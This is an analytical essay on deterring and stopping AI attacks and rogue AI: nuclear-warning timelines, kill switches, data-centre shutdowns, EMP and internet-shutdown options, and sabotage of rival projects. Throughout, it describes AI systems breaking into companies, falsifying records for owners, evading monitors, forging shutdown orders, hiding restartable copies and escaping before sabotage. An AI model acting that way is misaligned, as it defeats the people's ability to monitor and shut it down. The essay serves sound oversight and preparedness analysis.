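These gains depend on sensors built to recognise a missile. An AI attack on communications has no comparable signature, and Anthropic needed more than a month to judge why its own model had broken into real companies. AI might sort the evidence faster than people can, but only if someone kept the records. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a September 2026 warning from a group of American and Chinese security experts that an AI system interfering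 with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A 90-second process would help them decide in time but would not ensure that they decided correctly.

### Relying on the machine's advice

No government is known to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that a provision of the 2025 US defence act calls for keeping a human in the loop, and that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 to keep such decisions under human control. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology in California, told The New York Times that AI will still shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch.

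SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as to carrying it out. But researchers still disagree about what counts as meaningful human control. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's assessment is in the loop but has hardly any chance to find the computer's mistakes.

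A false report can get past people. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Drawing on CNN's account, Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the model was under direct human supervision. A ship takes days to cross an ocean, so the analysts probably had far longer to check their information than a president would have.

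The danger is easy to underestimate if people look only at the machine's accuracy. Let f be the chance that the system reports an attack that isn't happening, and c the chance that a person catches the mistake. The chance that the mistake gets through is

f × (1 − c)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with several minutes catch 90% of false reports, but catch only 50% when they have 90 seconds and a machine that is usually right. If the new system produces half as many false reports as the old one, 2.5 times as many still get through. The machine would have to produce 80% fewer false reports just to keep that number from rising. A very good system might do so, but this would be hard to prove in advance because, as AI Frontiers points out, there is no data from real nuclear wars to train it on.

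People may also lose the ability to check one sensor against the other. If one AI system merges the satellite and radar data into a single confident assessment, a fault in that system can make it look as if both sensors agree. It would be safer to show the president's advisers each sensor's report separately as well, though this takes longer to read.

A capable AI could exploit this by feeding the defender's system false data instead of cutting its communications. AI Frontiers notes that developers have historically found it very hard to make AI systems robust against deliberate deception. Two Chinese military institutes warned in a study this year that AI could amplify false data, according to Noude.

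Other Chinese writing has tended toward the opposite concern. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a 2018 analysis of 904 technical Chinese writings on AI, which found that the main worry in them was missing something real. American military analysts worried more about false alarms. The Chinese worry is understandable in a country that doubts whether its missiles would survive a first strike. In the model, suppose nothing would survive, w is 0.9, and an aid raises the chance of responding in time, q, from 0.5 to 0.8. The chance of retaliation then rises from 0.45 to 0.72. If there is a 90% chance that enough of the force survives, the same aid raises the chance of retaliation only from about 0.86 to 0.88, a small gain to weigh against the risk of acting on a false alarm.

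## Carrying out retaliation against an AI

If a state attacks with AI, its victim can retaliate against that state's forces, economy or leaders, as in any other war. A rogue AI has no territory or population to threaten, but it needs computers, electricity and network connections.

The table lists ways people could retaliate against an AI. Most of the times listed are rough estimates, because nobody has tried the larger measures against an AI. The one-day figure for the internet comes from Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), a RAND paper on stopping an AI that has spread around the world.

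| Measure | Who would order it | Time to carry out | Cost to people | How the AI might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop running the model | Its developer | Minutes to an hour (estimate) | Customers lose the service | Hide what it is doing, or move to other computers |
| Cut power to a data centre | The operator, or a court if the operator refuses | Minutes if the operator agrees, days or weeks through a court (estimate) | Other users of the building go offline | Take over the building's controls |
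| Destroy the hardware | The president, if the military does it | An hour or more for a known site (estimate) | Possible deaths, and possibly war if the site is abroad | Interfere with the order, or leave before the strike |
| Disconnect the internet | Governments and many private companies | About a day for the naming system; longer for cables (estimate) | Payments, supplies and emergency services suffer | Find other routes |
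| Set off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse | The president | About 30 minutes for one explosion, longer for many (estimate) | Widespread power failures and a risk of nuclear war | Interfere with the launch order, or shield its hardware |
| Release a specialised AI to attack it | A government or an AI company | Hours to days if it is ready, months if not (estimate) | Damaged computers, and perhaps a second AI out of control | Defeat it or take it over |

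The estimate for destroying hardware assumes a cruise missile, which takes about 70 minutes to fly 1,000 kilometres at 880 kilometres an hour. Planners also need time to prepare the strike.

### Shutting down a data centre

The easiest measure is for the developer to stop the model. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began requiring staff to pause any activity that sets off its monitoring alarm unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI says the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, which would have left enough time for the 30-minute check.

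But the developer can only stop an AI that it notices. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed half of the 40 every time.

If the AI is running on computers its developer does not control, somebody else has to turn them off. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this fast by cutting the electricity. The paper describes an AI agent that a mid-sized company has adapted for commercial hacking and runs on rented computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while giving its owner false records. The original developer cannot switch it off, and nobody has a complete list of the accounts it controls.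 The data centre's operator could shut down the computers but might refuse, and a court order would take time.

The electricity company could disconnect the building, but in two recent cases backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Many data centres store at least a day's fuel for their generators, so an AI might keep working for another day.

Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous AI. In a much worse emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles and send soldiers into the building. The obstacles therefore matter most early, before the danger is obvious, which is also when a shutdown would do the most good.

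In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency. A company that refused could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would clarify who can give the order, but it would help less with an AI running on somebody else's computers. A daily fine is also poorly suited to making a company act within the hour.

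A government can already get a model taken offline if the company cooperates. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. But Anthropic controlled the computers, and the models did not resist the shutdown.

The British government rejected a national kill switch in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). This is a good objection to a switch that only blocks public access, but a weaker one to a switch that could turn off a rogue AI in a British data centre. Even then, copies might survive abroad.

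### Vermeer's three global measures

Vermeer considers a much harder case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world or is about to, threatens people on a huge scale, and can survive without humans to maintain it. He looks for measures that the United States could take quickly on its own and that could reach the whole world, and examines three: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI.

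A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse. Wires pick it up, and the surge can damage whatever is connected to them. In July 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

At its strongest, the electromagnetic pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, or 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire, which could be enough to destroy small components. But a windowless metal building weakens the pulse about tenfold, so the same wire indoors would get about 50 volts. Vermeer thinks the construction of large data centres may protect them especially well. Nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

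A single explosion would also cover too little ground. The pulse exceeds 75% of its full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land would therefore take

0.1 × 150 million km² / 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

The nuclear detonations would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover, and nobody knows how much. Meanwhile, other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like an American first strike and might retaliate.

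Vermeer lists four assumptions that would all have to hold: the pulse damages the right equipment, enough suitable weapons are available, the AI is harmed more than humanity, and no other country responds with a massive nuclear attack. If each independently had a 50% chance of holding, there would be about a 6% chance that all four held. The assumption that the AI would be harmed more looks especially doubtful, because the pulse may damage power lines more reliably than computers indoors. An AI with generators and shielded robots might then recover before people did.

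Shutting down the internet could stop the AI's copies from spreading and coordinating, though it would not destroy the AI. One method relies on the routes that networks share to show which addresses they can reach. If all the large companies that run the internet's backbone withdrew their routes at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and there is no published list of them. Automatic systems might also treat the withdrawal as a fault and reverse it.

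The internet's naming system, which converts website names into numerical addresses, is easier for the Americans to reach. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after the servers were shut down. A capable AI could save the addresses in advance and be little affected, while people would lose most of the websites they use.

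The remaining method is to disconnect cables and the buildings where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest of these buildings and some important groups of undersea cables could disrupt most internet traffic. However, there are more than 1,500 such buildings and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect everything in time to stop a rogue AI.

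His third measure is to fight the AI with other AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue AI and delete it. People might have to give the hunter so much freedom that they could lose control of it too. But they could run it on entire data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power a little at a time.

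A hunter could move quickly if the owners of infected computers let it in. If it had to break in, the AISI test described earlier suggests that each well-protected network could take hours. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, thinks such tools would be more useful for removing a rogue AI after people have contained it, because the tools cannot immediately cut off its power or connections.

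Vermeer finds specialised AI more promising than the other two measures, though still very speculative. He concludes that none of today's tools is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. Action by the United States alone and at short notice would probably not be enough either, because foreign companies control much of the internet and foreign governments could misread its actions. Countries that had agreed on a plan beforehand could each shut down their own networks and data centres.

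These conclusions depend heavily on which measures Vermeer chose to study. He left out cutting power to particular data centres and isolating parts of a network, although he thinks such local measures are probably essential. His paper therefore gives good reason to doubt that people could stop an AI that has already spread everywhere, but little evidence about whether they could stop one that is still running in only a few known buildings.

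### Getting the order through

Sending the order may be the weakest step in the response chain, because even an order given in time has to travel through communications networks that an AI may already control.

The United States designed its nuclear communications with this danger in mind. A launch order can travel by landline, satellite and several kinds of radio, including very low frequencies that reach submarines underwater. Aircraft can launch the silo missiles by radio if the underground crews are dead. Crews are on duty day and night, practise regularly, and use secret codes to check that an order is genuine. A cyberattack might still delay the order.

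No comparable system seems to exist for private data centres. An official might have to find the operator's phone number and persuade whoever answers that the call is genuine. That person would have good reason to hesitate, since an AI can imitate a voice. Colgan and colleagues add that the AI could interfere with the computer systems that carry out the shutdown, or deceive the people who would order it.

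Officials may also start their response late. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an AI escaping human control should trigger an emergency response. By contrast, a president facing a missile attack has a prepared procedure to follow.

Whether retaliation succeeds also depends on how many people must receive the order. Nuclear retaliation can work even if some crews never hear from the president, and each crew needs only one working channel. If an AI has a 50% chance of breaking each of five independent channels, the chance that all five fail is only about 3%.

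Shutting down an AI may require reaching every site where it runs, and Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* notes that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres. Suppose there are 20 sites, each with one telephone line that has a 95% chance of working. The chance that all 20 get the order is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A second independent line at each site would cheaply raise it to about 95%. But an office telephone and a mobile may depend on the same company, so a single intrusion could disable both.

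Officials also need to act in the right order. If they disconnect the internet first, they may be unable to tell data centres to turn off their power. It would be better to send those orders first, or to agree in advance that operators will turn off the power if they lose contact.

Some proposals rely less on messages arriving. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. If the chips had to renew it regularly, an AI that cut people's communications could also cut off its own authorisation. To keep running, it would have to forge the authorisation, steal the codes or use older chips without the restriction. Gruetzemacher suggests power switches that people can operate by hand and no software can override, and that more than one person should be needed to turn the power back on.

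Making shutdowns easier also creates a new target. An AI that learned to forge shutdown orders could turn off hospitals' computers, or the ones its opponents were using to fight it. Operators would need a quick way to confirm that an order is genuine without relying on the network that delivered it.

### Stopping an attack and punishing one

Turning off an AI can stop it from achieving its goal, and it can also punish the AI by taking away something it values. Suppose an AI attacks to erase a rival's data and finishes within an hour. Turning it off three days later will not restore the data, but the AI will lose the chance to pursue its other goals.

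The model from the first section can include both effects. Let k be the share of its gain, G, that the AI has secured by the time people respond, and let P be the value of what they then take away. An attack that gets a response is worth kG − P to the AI, so its loss, L, is P − kG. The threat deters if

r > G / [(1 − k) × G + P]

where r is still the chance that retaliation happens, which here means that it also works. The table shows how high r has to be.

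| Share of the gain the AI keeps (k) | P is half of G | P equals G | P is three times G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: people stop the attack immediately | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Half | Cannot deter | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| All: people respond after the attack succeeds | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 0.33 |

Deterrence can still work when people respond slowly, if the AI has a lot to lose. When P is three times G, responding too late to stop the attack raises the chance of retaliation needed to deter the AI only from 25% to 33%. When P equals G, the same delay makes deterrence impossible.

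Stopping an attack without punishing the AI does not deter it either. If P is zero, even an instant and certain response only puts the AI back where it started, so it might as well try. It would have a reason to hold back only if the attempt itself left it worse off, for example by revealing that it was dangerous.

P is close to zero for an AI that cares only about a single attack and has already completed it. It may also be small if the AI can come back. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI, which means taking away its ability to act freely, from neutralising it so that it cannot return. He describes an AI that hides parts of itself on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that follows the news and restarts the AI when it finds reports that people are relaxing their restrictions. Being shut down for three days might be no worse for such an AI than waiting three days.

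People could keep the networks off until they had replaced the infected equipment, but they would suffer too. Gruetzemacher warns that days without digital infrastructure could cause severe shortages, and that an emergency shutdown of power and production could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. The AI might reasonably doubt that leaders would carry out such a shutdown.

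Suppose there is a 10% chance that leaders would order such a shutdown and a 50% chance that it would work. Then r is only 0.05, and even if the shutdown stopped the attack immediately, P would have to be more than 19 times G to deter the AI. Suppose instead that pausing a single model also has a 50% chance of working, but there is a 90% chance that its developer would do it. Then r is 0.45, and P only has to be more than about 1.2 times G. The milder threat may therefore deter more, provided the AI has not already moved elsewhere.

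Gruetzemacher proposes making the drastic measures less harmful to people by preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power. If a country could get through a week without the internet, its leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown, and an AI would have more reason to believe they would do it.

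## Retaliation that does not depend on speed

A country has two ways to depend less on how quickly its leaders decide. It can keep forces that survive an attack, so that leaders have hours or days to respond. Or it can act against a rival's AI project months earlier, before anyone can use the AI to attack.

### Riding out an attack

Missile submarines are the best-known survivable force. They can stay underwater for months, and an attacker must find one before it can sink it. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which drive between hiding places in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting. Spreading missiles out this way gives an attacker too many places to hit at once.

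Somebody who can give the order also has to survive. If the president dies, American law passes the office to the vice president, then to two leaders of Congress, then to the cabinet in a fixed order. One of them stays away when nearly all the others gather in one room, as they do for the State of the Union address. After a surprise attack, it might take hours to work out who was president. That delay would be far too long for missiles in silos, but acceptable for a submarine that can still fire a week later.

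Britain has also prepared for an attack that leaves nobody to give an order. Each prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the submarine commanders. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained the procedure in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. In it, the prime minister may order the commander to retaliate or not to. An attacker cannot know which, so it gains little by killing the prime minister quickly.

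The letters suit an AI attack less well. The prime minister writes them before the attack, without knowing who will be responsible, and a commander in mid-ocean has less evidence than almost anyone. If a rogue AI silenced Britain's radio stations and military links for several days, a commander might wrongly conclude that Russia had destroyed the country.

A surviving force also deters only attacks serious enough to justify using it. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans would not risk a nuclear war over it. They expect a country with far better AI to win wars of this kind even if its rivals' arsenals are intact. In the model of retaliation from the first section, survival raises s, but w stays low unless the attack threatens the country itself.

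### Could AI find the weapons?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks hiding nuclear weapons will not be enough to protect them. According to Goldstein and Salib, he claims that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, could find an enemy's weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

Goldstein and Salib consider this possible but far from obvious. The first nuclear weapons contained no computers, and long-range missiles can work with technology familiar to engineers of the 1950s. The weapons are not on a network, so an AI cannot hack them directly, although it might hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

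Lalwani and her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, conclude that AI probably will not end nuclear deterrence. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy almost every weapon, cut the weapons off from their commanders, or shoot down whatever the victim launched. They expect AI to help with each of these tasks, but not to give an attacker the near-certainty of success it would need.

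Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and only low-frequency sound carries far. Submarines are getting quieter while shipping makes the oceans noisier. They are so hard to hear that nuclear submarines have occasionally collided with each other. To find a submarine, an AI could combine many faint clues, such as sonar recordings, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the slight wake that a satellite's radar might pick up. The defender can respond by jamming the sensors or by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

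Submarines have not always been able to hide. Winter-Levy mentions that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through a narrow gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Navy could never be sure of sinking them all, though. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of sinking each of ten submarines at sea. If the outcomes are independent, it has only a 35% chance of sinking all ten, and one survivor could carry as many as 200 warheads. But a new sensor that found one submarine would probably find the others too, so the odds could be much worse for the defender.

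Trucks are easier to find than submarines. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine, and AI is good at going through them. The attacker also needs fresh information, because the truck keeps moving. If it can drive in any direction, the area it might be in is

π × (speed × time since the last sighting)²

Thirty minutes after it was last seen, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres. If the attacker's warhead lands after only 10 minutes, the area is about 140 square kilometres. Doubling the truck's speed makes the area four times as large, which is why Winter-Levy lists faster driving among the cheap countermeasures. Others include decoy trucks and nets over roads.

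*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that high costs have protected nuclear weapons more than physical limits have. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford enough radar satellites to watch the whole world, day and night, for trucks and submarine wakes. Satellites with lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light, could detect even a stationary submarine within about 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. The satellites would reveal each submarine only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

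The attacker might not have to destroy every weapon if it could shoot down the missiles that were left. Today, shooting down a missile costs more than building one. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, the attacker would have the cost advantage. But Pimpale predicts a tenfold cut, which would only make the two prices equal, and the country with the missiles could regain the advantage by adding decoys, which are much cheaper than real warheads.

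Pimpale is more persuasive in arguing that defenders would struggle to keep up. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that shipbuilders began the first of America's new missile submarines in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI found a weakness that only a new submarine could fix, the fix would come far too late, though defenses such as nets and decoys are quicker.

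The defender also has to know that it needs them. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites or an ocean full of sensors, but they might not notice if the United States started using better software to analyse the images and signals it already collects. The New York Times review found that Chinese military researchers already worry that American AI will find their missiles. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress in AI could create dangerous periods in which one country can find another's weapons before the other has adapted. They expect governments to take much longer to adopt a breakthrough than AI takes to produce it, but this delay would restrain a rogue AI less.

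### How a cyberattack could use up the time

Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider attacks on computer networks the most plausible way for AI to weaken retaliation. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI does little to help an attacker destroy a bunker 700 metres underground, but it might find flaws in the software that connects the bunker to the missiles.

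They also concede that a cyberattack, though it might not stop retaliation for good, could delay it long enough for an attacker to destroy the mobile launchers and submarines, according to the summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026). A force that was supposed to be able to wait would then have to retaliate before it was destroyed.

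How long a state has to retaliate depends on how fast the attacker can find and destroy its surviving weapons. Suppose 20 mobile launchers survive the first strike, and each hour the attacker destroys 20% of those that remain. About two are left after 10 hours, and probably none after a day. If the attacker instead finds and sinks 1% of the remaining submarines each day, about three-quarters are still at sea after a month. Leaders with such submarines could take weeks to restore contact and identify the attacker, while leaders with only the mobile launchers would have a few hours.

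The attacker has serious problems too. Nuclear networks are probably among the best protected a country has, and an intruder that stays inside one for months risks discovery. The attacker also cannot test its malware on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war. It would have to build a copy to test on, and if it has never seen the original, it cannot know whether the copy is accurate.

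Governments can reduce the danger by letting more people order a launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest this as a response to AI-controlled drones that could assassinate the president, but warn that such measures make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Winter-Levy has the same worry about dispersed weapons that communicate less often with their commanders. These measures help a country survive a deliberate attack, but they also raise the risk of an accident every day.

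Strategists disagree about how complete a disarming strike has to be. Many academics think that if an attack destroyed 90% of an arsenal, the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. The US government has long thought that limiting the damage is worthwhile, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Lalwani doubts that a president would risk either loss on an AI's assurance that it had found every Chinese weapon. A rogue AI would have less reason to hold back, because it has no cities to lose.

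### What would count as survivable against an AI

RAND has proposed a strategy that resembles riding out a nuclear attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and to develop ways of countering an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whichever way the race to AGI goes and to leave leaders with as many options as possible, not to win the race or slow it down.

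Their RAND colleague Mazarr recommends similar steps in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He proposes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, keeping backups, and training the public to cope when systems fail. He compares this to the guaranteed retaliation that kept the peace in the Cold War. The comparison is only partly right, because resilience does not punish the attacker, so a country still needs something to retaliate with.

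Existing weapons, such as missile submarines, are enough to retaliate against a state. The equivalent for a rogue AI is any means of turning off its computers that people can still use after it has taken over the networks.

| What a survivable force needs | How a missile submarine meets the need | A possible equivalent against a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker cannot reach it | It hides in the ocean | The manual power switches that Gruetzemacher suggests |
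| It can receive an order | Very low frequency radio | Radios, couriers and telephone lines that do not depend on the internet |
| It can act without an order | A letter of last resort | Written instructions for staff to cut the power after a set time without contact |
| It still works after a delay | Military bases and cities stay where they are | It works only while the AI runs in places people can reach |

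Some of this would be cheap, since a data centre can test a manual switch during ordinary maintenance. Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises wanted a detailed plan in place before a crisis. A printed copy of such a plan would still be readable if the networks failed.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* recommends preparing dedicated teams and placing their equipment in advance. It also warns that AI models learn from public discussions of how to catch them, so publishing detailed plans could reveal them to the adversary. Submarines can deter an attack while their locations stay secret, because their existence is widely known. A government could likewise announce that it has shutdown teams, and even film them practising, without revealing their locations or radio frequencies.

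The last row of the table is the main difficulty. A submarine commander can wait a month because the targets will still be there. A rogue AI may be running in 20 data centres when people first learn of it. If it can double that number every day, it will be in 2,560 a week later. A shutdown force that survives but waits may have too many data centres to shut down. Riding out an attack is therefore a good response to a state that uses AI, but it is a good response to a rogue AI only if something keeps the AI from spreading in the meantime.

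### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Governments could avoid this problem by acting before the AI is powerful enough to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project. Knowing this should deter each state from trying. The paper argues that the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are easy to spy on and damage.

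The sabotage would start small and get worse if the project continued:

- Spies read the developers' messages and learn what the project is doing.
- Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt the training, so that the finished AI performs badly.
- Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
- Missiles destroy the data centre.
- The attackers threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

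MAIM's name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to act before one. They compare MAIM to attempts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The response chain therefore starts with a rival's research and ends when the rival's AI is strong enough to protect itself.

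Suppose, using invented numbers, that spies need two months to notice a dangerous project, leaders need one month to decide, and the sabotage takes another month. If the project needs six months to become dangerous, there are two months to spare, and leaders don't have to make an emergency decision.

### Would there really be months?

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI takes over AI research completely. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. Spies whose information was three months old would then have missed as much progress as used to take two and a half years.

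David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, thinks the recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. If Abecassis is right, the response in the example above would come more than three months too late, and it would still be too late if leaders decided instantly.

Rivals could set an earlier trigger, such as the construction of a very large data centre, which satellites can detect. But a data centre that will automate AI research may look just like one that will run chatbots. Acting earlier gives leaders more time but worse evidence, much as a president gains time by launching on a satellite warning without waiting for radar confirmation.

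Inspections would help. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could check a rival's data centre and report only whether it was building a dangerous model, without revealing any secrets. Tan finds that verification slows the race during development, but that the situation becomes unstable near the end, when one side may try to break out.

Mazarr expects progress to be slow and uneven, with no single moment when one country leaps ahead. That would give rivals time but no obvious reason to strike. Delaney identifies the same tension in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Rivals may be caught unawares if AI improves too quickly, but they can catch up without sabotage if it improves too slowly. MAIM works best in between, where AI becomes decisive over months or a few years.

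### What the threat of sabotage can deter

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that the threat may not deter even if everyone believes it. A government loses its AI project whether it stops the project itself or carries on and suffers sabotage, so it might as well carry on.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let m be the chance that sabotage stops the project, C the cost of the project, G the gain from success, and N the loss from letting a rival win. If sabotage does nothing except stop the project, a government is better off not trying only when

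m > 1 − C / (G + N)

If the project costs a fifth of what success is worth, and the government loses nothing by holding back, sabotage has to work more than 80% of the time to deter the government. If losing to a rival would be as bad as winning would be good, it has to work more than 90% of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat also makes the project more expensive, because the government has to spend money protecting it, and that rivals can escalate to harsher measures. Both points strengthen the case for deterrence, but the second relies on an ordinary threat of punishment, with the usual danger of war.

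According to Mazarr's later account, Rehman and colleagues also argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to trying to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but delaying one project would take much less. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

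The lack of a clear red line is harder to dismiss. A country can add computing power in small steps of the kind Schelling described. Delaney answers that vague threats can work, and gives the example of Russia, which is careful even though it does not know exactly when NATO would shoot down one of its aircraft. Mazarr fears that vagueness would make each side watch the other with near-paranoia, in what he and his colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

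Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming the United States is ahead and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The combined chance is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but each step would have to be about 80% likely for the combined chance to reach 50%.

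The United States and China may sabotage each other even if both would be better off refraining. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a single round of the race between them. In the model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, so both do.

MAIM also conflicts with riding out an attack. It relies on data centres staying vulnerable, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify them. Frelinger and Mueller want the AI industry to be harder to disrupt. A government could partly reconcile the two aims by giving its own staff a manual switch, which would let them stop a rogue AI without making the data centre easier for foreigners to attack. But it could hardly promise its rivals that they could disable its projects while making those projects as resilient as possible.

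All of these threats are aimed at the governments and companies that decide whether to build an AI, and they do not deter the AI itself. If they work, no one builds a superintelligence. If they fail, or a company builds one by accident, the AI has no reason to care that its makers broke a rule. The threat of sabotage might even make the AI more dangerous, because an AI that learned a foreign government was about to destroy its data centre would have a reason to escape or attack before it was ready.

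## Automatic retaliation and automatic pauses

Survivable forces and early sabotage are both meant to give people more time. The remaining option is to automate the steps that people are too slow to take. Software could launch missiles, cut the power to a data centre or disconnect an infected computer from its network without human approval.

How sure the software should be depends heavily on whether people can undo what it does. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, B the harm that responding prevents if it is real, and C the harm that responding causes if it is false. Responding is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

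p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that disconnecting a computer by mistake wastes one hour of work, while disconnecting an infected one saves 99 hours of repairs. Disconnecting is then worthwhile if the chance of infection is above 1%. If a mistaken nuclear launch would do 99 times as much harm as a justified one would prevent, the software would have to estimate the chance of a real attack at more than 99% before launching. The real ratio may be higher, because retaliation prevents little damage once an attack has landed, while a launch on a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

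### Giving subordinates the authority in advance

Pre-delegation gives subordinates advance authority to retaliate under stated conditions. It removes the leader from the response chain without substituting a machine. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

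Pre-delegation could save some of the 16 minutes that Blair's later timeline allows for reaching the president, getting a decision and sending the order, but a commander would still have to assess the warning and might deliberate as long as the president would. The American arrangement applied only after explosions, so it was not a way to launch before incoming missiles arrived. It stopped an attacker from preventing retaliation by killing a few leaders but, as pre-delegation usually does, raised the risk of unauthorised launch.

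### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built a more elaborate system for the same purpose. Its name was Perimeter, and its nickname was the Dead Hand. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains how it fitted into Soviet launch procedures, and Blair describes the equipment. Together they give roughly this sequence:

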